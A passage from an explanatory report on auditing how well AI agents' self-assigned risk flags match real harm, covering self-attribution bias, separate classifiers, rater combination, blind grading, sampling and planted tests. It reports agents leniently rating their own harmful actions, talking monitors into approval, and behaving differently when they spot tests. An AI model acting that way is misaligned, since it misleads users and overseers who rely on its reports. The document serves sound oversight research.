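In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing self-assigned severity ratings. They asked ten models, including GPT-5, to score how risky or how correct various actions were. Sometimes the model rated an action presented in a new conversation. At other times it rated the action in a follow-up to its own output, or wrote the action and the rating in a single response, which is roughly how OpenHands collects its labels.

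Models rated actions as safer when the actions appeared to be their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it appeared to have just sent the documents itself. Large shifts toward higher risk were five to ten times rarer. In a coding test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments that led models to write insecure code. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve such code.

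The bias was stronger for bad work than for good, which made it harder to tell the two apart from the ratings. A developer can't fix this by lowering the confirmation threshold, since that would work only if the bias lowered every rating by the same amount. On programming tasks, Khullar and colleagues measured how often a model scored a working solution above a broken one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 99% in a new conversation, 92% when the model rated its earlier output, and 89% when it rated its work in the same response.

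Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own turns of the conversation, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. The bias was much weaker when a model rated another model's code in the same format, so a test that uses prepared examples could miss it.

These tests were short and simple, and they used models that are no longer the newest. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH labels that late-2026 models give their own actions match the harm those actions do. Some evidence suggests that newer models still favour themselves. In *K-Bench* (2026), which compared models on scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but markedly less strict with its own work, even though the researchers had hidden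 which model had produced it. That study measured the quality of the work rather than the risk of an agent's actions.

### What a separate rater sees

A separate rater can avoid this bias because it hasn't just written the action. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a step. It removes the results of tool calls because they may contain text written by an attacker.

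Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks the classifier handles short transcripts better, and that a short transcript gives the agent less chance to sway the verdict with its own account of events. When the classifier was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

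The classifier's 0.4% rate of blocking harmless actions is more certain than its 17% miss rate, because it comes from 10,000 real actions. The miss rate comes from nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed. The miss rate was 5.7% on 1,000 invented attempts to send private data elsewhere, and 11% in Anthropic's later study with 1,053 testers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the automatic mode was the default for new interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

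A separate rater can still be inaccurate. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares the error rates of several protection systems for agents, using the older model GPT-4o and the AgentDojo benchmark. The next table applies some of those rates, and Anthropic's, to the running example of 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous.

| Rater | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Dangerous actions flagged | Precision |
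|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier | 0.4% | 17% | 40 | 16.6 | 29% |
| TAS | 36.7% | 3.9% | 3,661 | 19.2 | 0.5% |
| Progent | 37.3% | 46.5% | 3,721 | 10.7 | 0.3% |
| GuardAgent | 65.1% | 5.0% | 6,494 | 19.0 | 0.3% |
| Sentinel | 89.8% | 5.0% | 8,963 | 19.0 | 0.2% |

Sentinel misses few dangerous actions because it flags almost everything. Its precision is barely above the base rate of 0.2%, so an action it flags is hardly more likely to be dangerous than an average one. A low miss rate is therefore not enough to recommend a rater. These results come from a different test and an older model, so they don't show that Anthropic's classifier is better by the margins in the table.

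### The cost of taking the worst verdict

OpenHands can combine the agent's self-rating with ratings from separate raters and use the highest one. If three raters each flag 5% of harmless actions by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them flags a given harmless action is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Together they therefore flag about 14% of harmless actions.

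If each rater also flags 80% of dangerous actions, the running example becomes:

| | One rater | Three raters, highest rating | Three raters, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 5% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms | 499 | 1,423 | 72 |
| Dangerous actions flagged, on average | 16 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Precision | 3% | 1.4% | 20% |

Using the highest of the three ratings catches almost every dangerous action, but reading the prompts would take about 12 hours instead of just over four, and people might well stop long before the end. More accurate raters would leave much less to read. If each overflagged only 0.4% of harmless actions, the three together would produce about 119 false alarms.

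A majority vote scores better than a single rater on every measure in the table, but that advantage depends on the raters making different mistakes. If three raters always make the same mistakes, they're no better than one, however the developer combines their ratings. Real models often do make the same mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before starting, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

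A majority vote also lets two poor raters overrule a good one. For example, a fixed rule that recognises a command for wiping a disk is nearly always right, so letting two models outvote it would make little sense. A developer could use the highest rating for a few such rules and a majority vote, or a slower second check, for everything else.

Rater failures also cause false alarms. Barbaste and colleagues report that when a rater fails, OpenHands acts as if it had returned HIGH. That's a safe default when failures are rare, but a rater that crashed on 1% of actions would add about 100 prompts in the running example.

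### What the agent's own rating can add

The agent has read files and results of earlier commands that a rater like Anthropic's never receives. Some of the six features in *AURA-Eval* can be rated without that information. The command itself often shows how harmful the direct result would be, and whether anyone will review the action can be checked in the software. But the agent may be the only one to have seen how many records a search matched, whether a file contains health data, which other programs rely on a setting, or whether there's a backup.

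The agent can also report that it guessed. In an incident from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent reported that it had matched the job only by name, the user would know what to check, which they wouldn't know from a HIGH severity rating alone.

A model's internal activity may contain more information about risk than the label it gives. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained a small program to predict the risk level of a model's next tool call from the model's internal activity just before the call. The predictions were right about 90% of the time for the open-weight model GPT-OSS and 89% for Gemma. However, at least 83% of the GPT-OSS calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been right nearly as often. The program was poor at identifying medium-risk calls.

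Taking the highest rating discards much of what the agent knows. If a fixed rule has rated a folder's deletion HIGH, the agent can't lower the rating, even if it created the folder. Letting the agent overrule the rule would remove that false alarm, but Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the agent would also approve some of its own worst actions.

A developer could instead ask the agent for facts that the harness can verify. If the agent reports that it created the folder during this session, the harness can look for the command in its log and lower the rating only if it finds one. The rating then depends less on the agent's judgement but still benefits from its knowledge of where to look. This wouldn't work for facts that the log doesn't record, such as whether anyone still needs an old file.

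For those cases, the developer could show the proposed action and the relevant tool results to the same model in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues think the bias they found is relatively easy to avoid this way. But the extra model call loses the speed and low cost that made self-rating attractive, and the tool results could expose the rater to the hostile text that Anthropic keeps away from its classifier.

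## How to audit whether flags are calibrated

To check calibration, an auditor needs a log of each action, its label, what the agent had seen by then, and the user's answer to any prompt. The hard parts are deciding what counts as severe and finding enough severe actions to check. Severe actions are so rare that an agent could mark everything LOW and be right almost every time.

### A severity scale based on consequences

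The auditor should fix the scale before looking at any labels, and the scale should describe what an action does rather than what type of command it is. Under the OpenHands table, the correct label for `rm -rf /tmp/cache` is HIGH. On a scale of lost work, that label is about as wrong as it could be, because deleting a cache usually loses little work.

Anthropic used a scale of this kind to compare its automated check for Claude Code with manual approval. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged and had a model grade each one for harm from 0 to 10. The company describes three points on the scale:

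| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious damage to a system in live use | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, again from 0 to 10. Flag auditors should do the same, because a wrong label and a needless confirmation prompt are different faults. If a user orders the agent to delete a table of customers, HIGH is accurate, but the user may learn nothing new from the prompt. If the auditor records only that the prompt was needless, the developer might lower the agent's ratings instead of fixing the confirmation policy.

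An action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions under the automated check. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and they exclude any harm the monitoring missed. They also cover only accounts whose users let Anthropic use their data. Users chose their own mode, so people who approve actions by hand may simply do riskier work. Anthropic does not report checking the model's grades against human grades.

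A random sample avoids the first problem. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude scored 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls for risk from 1 to 10. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which would be 80 in the 10,000-action example. That category includes emailing a customer, so an irreversible action isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying data because of privacy rules, and Claude saw each call without the rest of the session.

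The auditor also has to decide how to treat harm that is severe but unlikely. The rubric Tang and colleagues used to grade agents gives the same score to a likely mild harm and a possible severe one. That may be a sensible way to rank agents, but the score doesn't show whether an agent misjudges likelihood or severity. Graders should record the two separately and combine them afterwards.

### Graders who can't see the label

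The graders should see the action and what the agent knew, but not the agent's label or its explanation, because someone who has just read a HIGH label will tend to look for reasons why the action was dangerous. Graders should also judge the harm that was likely at the time, so a reckless deletion should still count as risky even if the folder happened to be empty.

Users' answers are already in the log, but they can't replace graders because users may approve dangerous actions. If users were as careless as Anthropic's testers, they would refuse only about two of the 16 dangerous actions flagged in the better version of the running example. An auditor who treated every approved action as safe would then put precision at about 4% instead of 29%, and the developer would cut useful flags. Trębacz and colleagues partly rely on approvals in this way. They measured how often OpenAI's reviewer accepted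 requests that users had approved, which is a fair test of how little the reviewer interrupts people but not of whether its decisions are right.

Graders make mistakes, so at least two should rate each action separately. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. In a check of their benchmark, Shang and colleagues had three people label each item. Alpha was 0.76 for whether an action was safe, but only 0.51 for how well the agent had recognised the risk. If alpha for severity ratings is as low as 0.51, the auditor should rewrite the scale before blaming the agent for disagreeing with the graders.

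Models can do much of the grading if people handle the disputed cases. In the same check, a panel of five models matched the human verdict on safety 79% of the time overall, but 97% when all five agreed. An auditor could accept unanimous verdicts, checking a few by hand, and send split verdicts to people.

### Comparing reported and found severity

Suppose graders have rated a random sample of 200 actions by an agent that does unusually risky work. The numbers are invented.

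| Agent reported | Found LOW | Found MEDIUM | Found HIGH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 120 | 8 | 2 | 130 |
| MEDIUM | 20 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| HIGH | 10 | 7 | 8 | 25 |
| Total | 150 | 35 | 15 | 200 |

The agent and the graders agree on 148 of the 200 actions, or 74%, which is slightly fewer than the 150 they would agree on if the agent marked every action LOW.

Precision is 92% for LOW labels (120 of 130), 44% for MEDIUM and 32% for HIGH. The agent labeled 8 of the 15 severe actions HIGH, a recall of 53%. If only HIGH labels trigger a confirmation prompt, the other seven ran without one.

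Weighted kappa puts the whole table into one number and counts a large error more heavily than a small one. The simplest version counts how many levels apart each pair of ratings is. Here 40 actions are one level off and 12 are two levels off, a total of 64. If the agent had handed out the same number of each label at random, the expected total would be about 121. Then:

weighted kappa = 1 − 64 ÷ 121 = 0.47

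A perfect agent would have a kappa of 1, and an agent that marks everything LOW would have a kappa of 0. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, so the auditor should also count how many ratings were too high and how many were too low. The audited agent rated 37 actions too high and 15 too low.

Some agents report a probability of harm instead of a level. Their Brier score is the average of the quadratic loss described earlier, so lower is better. Take another invented sample, of 1,000 actions:

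| Reported chance of harm | Actions | Did harm | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| 20% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| 80% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The audited agent's Brier score is 0.0249. An agent that always reported the base rate of 2.5% would score slightly better, at 0.0244. But the audited agent clearly separates riskier actions from safer ones, and just reports the larger risks at double their actual rate. If the developer's software halves every report of 20% or 80%, the score improves to 0.0209.

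That correction works only if the agent can tell bad actions from good ones. Kaddour and colleagues found a case where it mostly couldn't. When they rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions of its own success, the average gap between predicted and actual rates fell to about one percentage point. Yet given a working solution and a failed one, the model had rated the working one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rescaled predictions were accurate on average, but a user couldn't rely on them to decide which solutions to distrust.

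### Claude's severity ratings against experts'

The largest published check of this kind covers ratings of software flaws, not of an agent's actions. Anthropic uses Claude to find security flaws in open-source programs and rate their severity, and outside security firms then review many of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports that experts gave the same rating as Claude in 89% of 198 cases and were within one level in 98%.

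By November the comparison covered 1,868 flaws, and exact agreement was 88%. Anthropic (2026) publishes the full table on its disclosure dashboard:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Weighted kappa is about 0.77, much better than in the invented example. But Claude overused the top label, "critical". The firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings, a precision of 56%, although Claude caught 90% of the flaws that the firms considered critical. Claude's rating was higher in three-quarters of the disagreements. This overrating is hard to see from kappa alone because most of the flaws were high severity, and Claude rated those well.

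The table also leaves out false positives. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected to the April figures because Anthropic hadn't revealed how often the model flagged sound code. The dashboard now shows that reviewers rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings they checked, or about 6%. The checked findings weren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious.

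It's also unclear whether the reviewers saw Claude's ratings before making their own. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude's rating is recorded before any outside review, so no one can adjust it later. But in a separate update, Anthropic describes the reviewers as "re-assessing" severity, and neither account rules out that they saw the first rating. If they did, the 88% figure may be too high.

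The people who maintain the software agree with Claude's severity ratings much less. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a smaller comparison, by the security company Echo, of 27 published flaws that independent scorers or maintainers had also rated. Claude had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one, and only one of its eight critical ratings matched theirs. Claude described one flaw as letting an attacker take control of other customers' workflows, but the maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password.

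Maintainers know how people use their software, but they aren't neutral graders of its flaws, because severe ones embarrass them. An agent's auditor also has to choose between a grader who knows the context and one who is more neutral. The user knows, for example, whether anyone needs a particular folder, while an outside grader has less reason to excuse the agent. Using both and reporting their results separately shows how much of the error comes from missing context.

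### Dangerous actions that nobody flagged

Checking only the flagged actions gives precision but not recall. In the worse version of the running example, four dangerous actions hide among 9,485 unflagged ones, a rate of 0.042%. If a share p of actions is dangerous, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once n is about 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.042%, an auditor would therefore need about 7,100 checks without a single dangerous action. At two minutes each, that is six weeks of full-time work. (The rule assumes a much longer log than this one, where 7,100 checks would find about three of the four.)

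Auditors can save most of that work by checking suspicious actions more often. Suppose a separate, very sensitive rater marks 500 of the 9,485 actions as suspicious, including all four dangerous ones. The auditor checks half of these and one in 50 of the other 8,985, about 430 in all. On average, the checked actions include two dangerous ones. Each counts twice because only half the suspicious actions were checked, so the estimate is four, the true number. Without this reweighting, the estimated rate would be two in 430, or 0.47%, which is 11 times too high. A purely random sample of 430 would miss all four dangerous actions 83% of the time.

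Recall in the table of 200 actions needs the same correction if the auditor deliberately checks more HIGH labels. If the auditor checked ten times as many, 80 of the 87 truly HIGH actions in the sample would be labelled correctly, and uncorrected recall would be 92% instead of 53%.

The method depends on the separate rater. If 180 checks of the unsuspicious group find no dangerous actions, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 1.7% of that group are dangerous, which could still be 150 actions. The rater should therefore be a different model from the agent, or a set of rules, so that it is less likely to overlook the same dangers. The auditor should also include any incidents that users reported, regardless of how the rater classified them.

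Small grading errors can also badly distort the recall estimate. Suppose graders wrongly call 1% of harmless actions dangerous. If they checked the whole log, they would count about 95 harmless unflagged actions as missed dangers, on top of the four real ones, and measured recall would be about 18% instead of 80%. With sampling, a single such mistake in the unsuspicious group counts as 50 missed dangers. Someone with time to investigate should confirm every apparent miss.

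### Planted cases and matched pairs

Dangerous actions are rare in real use, so auditors also need to create test cases. Trębacz and colleagues measured usability on real traffic but safety on synthetic cases, because OpenAI's logs contained too few dangerous actions. Their reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unrequested data transfers, and 99.3% of planted attacks aimed at running code or stealing data. When they added attacks that deleted or altered data, the denial rate for attacks fell to 90.2%. But the team often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious. Blind graders should therefore rate how serious planted cases are before anyone uses them, so that auditors can distinguish misses from reasonable disagreements.

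A self-rating agent is harder to test this way than a separate rater. It has to choose the dangerous action itself, because models judge their own actions more leniently than they judge prepared examples. The auditor can cut off a logged session just before a risky step, as Shang and colleagues did, and have the agent write and label its next action without running that action. If the agent chooses a safe action, the auditor has no label for a dangerous action to score.

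Matched pairs show which risks the agent overlooks. The auditor changes one of *AURA-Eval*'s six risk features and keeps the rest of the situation the same. For example, the agent emails a file to one colleague in one version and to the whole company in the other. If the graders' severity rating rises by a level, the agent's should too. Shang and colleagues kept an altered case only when model reviewers confirmed that only the intended feature had changed. Fifty pairs per feature would be enough to reveal a feature the agent often overlooks. If the agent's rating rose in 30 of the 50, the true rate would probably lie between 46% and 72%.

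Removing oversight needs a different rule, which is that an agent's risk label should never fall when the user leaves. The user's absence may change how likely harm is, but not how bad it would be, so the label might reasonably rise or, if it measures only severity, stay the same.

The auditor should also run each case several times. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this with its action classifier. When the same case passed six times and failed four, the cause was usually a vague policy or prompt.

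A planted case is useful only if the agent doesn't recognise it as a test, because an agent that does might label more carefully than it would at work. Tests can be easy to spot. Anthropic suspected that many of the apparent data thefts in its random sample of tool calls were evaluations, and the agent may well notice the same signs. Lightly edited real sessions are safer to use than invented emergencies. The auditor can also ask another model to sort planted sessions from real ones. If it does much better than chance, the agent probably could too. The agent may also be recognising the tests if it labels nearly every planted danger correctly but misses many of the real ones found by sampling.

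### Changes over time

The share of actions marked HIGH is easy to track because it requires no graders. In the better version of the running example, the agent raises 56 flags per 10,000 actions. That count would vary between about 41 and 71 by chance alone, or more widely if risky actions come in bunches, so a rise to 90 would need an explanation.

A rise in the share of HIGH labels may mean that users have started giving the agent riskier work. To check, the developer can have each new version of the model label the same few hundred logged situations. If the share of HIGH labels also rises on this fixed set, the cause is a change in the agent rather than in the work. Trębacz and colleagues also track which commands their reviewer sees most often and how often users override the reviewer. Tracking the most frequent commands would reveal a single harmless command that accounts for many of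 the HIGH labels.

### Testing the people who read the flags

A log of labels can't show whether users still read the flags, so the auditor has to test the readers as well.

Airports have tested their security officers with fake threats for decades. Their X-ray machines sometimes project a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife onto a passenger's bag, then record whether the officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport. The machines added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags and immediately told officers whether an alarm had been a test.

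Officers who caught more projected threats were also more likely to catch real objects that testers tried to smuggle through, although the share caught was lower for real objects, at 79%. One reason for the gap may be that some projections look artificial. In an earlier study at another airport, officers considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

A developer could similarly replace the text of an occasional prompt with a dangerous command that never runs, as Anthropic did with its testers, and tell the user immediately afterwards. Users should know in general that such tests happen, as the officers do. The tests might also help users catch real dangers, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In the worse version of the running example, only 3% of flags are true. If 2.9% of the prompts were planted dangers, the share that users should refuse would roughly double.

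Scoring individual users would take too long. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per officer before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. If planted tests make up 2.9% of prompts, a user would see 100 tests in about 3,400 prompts. An agent that raises 56 flags per 10,000 actions would need about 600,000 actions to produce that many prompts. A company can pool results across its users instead. With 200 planted prompts in each of two periods, it would detect a fall in q from 90% to 80% about four times out of five, and a fall of that size cancelled the benefit of the 400 doubtful flags.

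Response times are easier to measure than whether reviewers catch planted dangers, but they are much weaker evidence of inattention, because experienced users also read faster. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the action is more complex.

### When the audit becomes a target

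If developers train an agent to do well on an audit, its results can improve without its flags getting better. It is easy to raise either precision or recall by lowering the other, so the auditor should always report both.

Test cases also become less informative with reuse. Officers at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied caught more projected threats each year, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the officers had become more skilled or had learned the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, and the researchers recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores, which gives officers another reason to learn the images.

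Keeping some test cases secret is the best protection against a check being tuned to the test. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated check, it showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. Apollo tried the withheld set after Anthropic had strengthened the check, which now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic couldn't have tuned the check to these attacks, so the improvement was probably real.

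### Matching the repair to the result

Each audit result calls for a different repair, and the wrong repair can make things worse. For example, if an agent overflags because the definition of risk is too broad, penalising overflagging in training may also stop it from flagging genuine dangers.

| Audit result | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Low precision for HIGH, mostly from one kind of command | Definition too broad | Rewrite the definition for that case |
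| Most ratings too high or too low by a similar amount | Consistent bias | Rescale the ratings or move the threshold, then look for the cause in training |
| Harmless and dangerous actions get similar ratings | Poor judgement or missing facts | Use a separate rater, or have the harness supply the facts |
| Ratings rise when the model sees the same action in a new conversation | Leniency towards its own work | Collect the rating in a new conversation |
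| Labels ignore one feature in matched pairs | Blind spot | Add a rule for it, such as a higher rating for mass emails |
| The same case gets different labels on each run | Vague instructions | Tighten the wording and test again |
| Labels are accurate, but users miss planted dangers | Diluted flags or habituated readers | Cut the number of prompts, change how HIGH looks, or block the worst actions outright |

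If the audit finds several faults, the developer should fix the definitions first, because every other measure depends on them. After changing a threshold, the developer should check the unflagged actions again. The Boston hospital's experience suggests that readers may still respond poorly to flags after the labels are fixed, so the developer should keep planting test prompts for months afterward.
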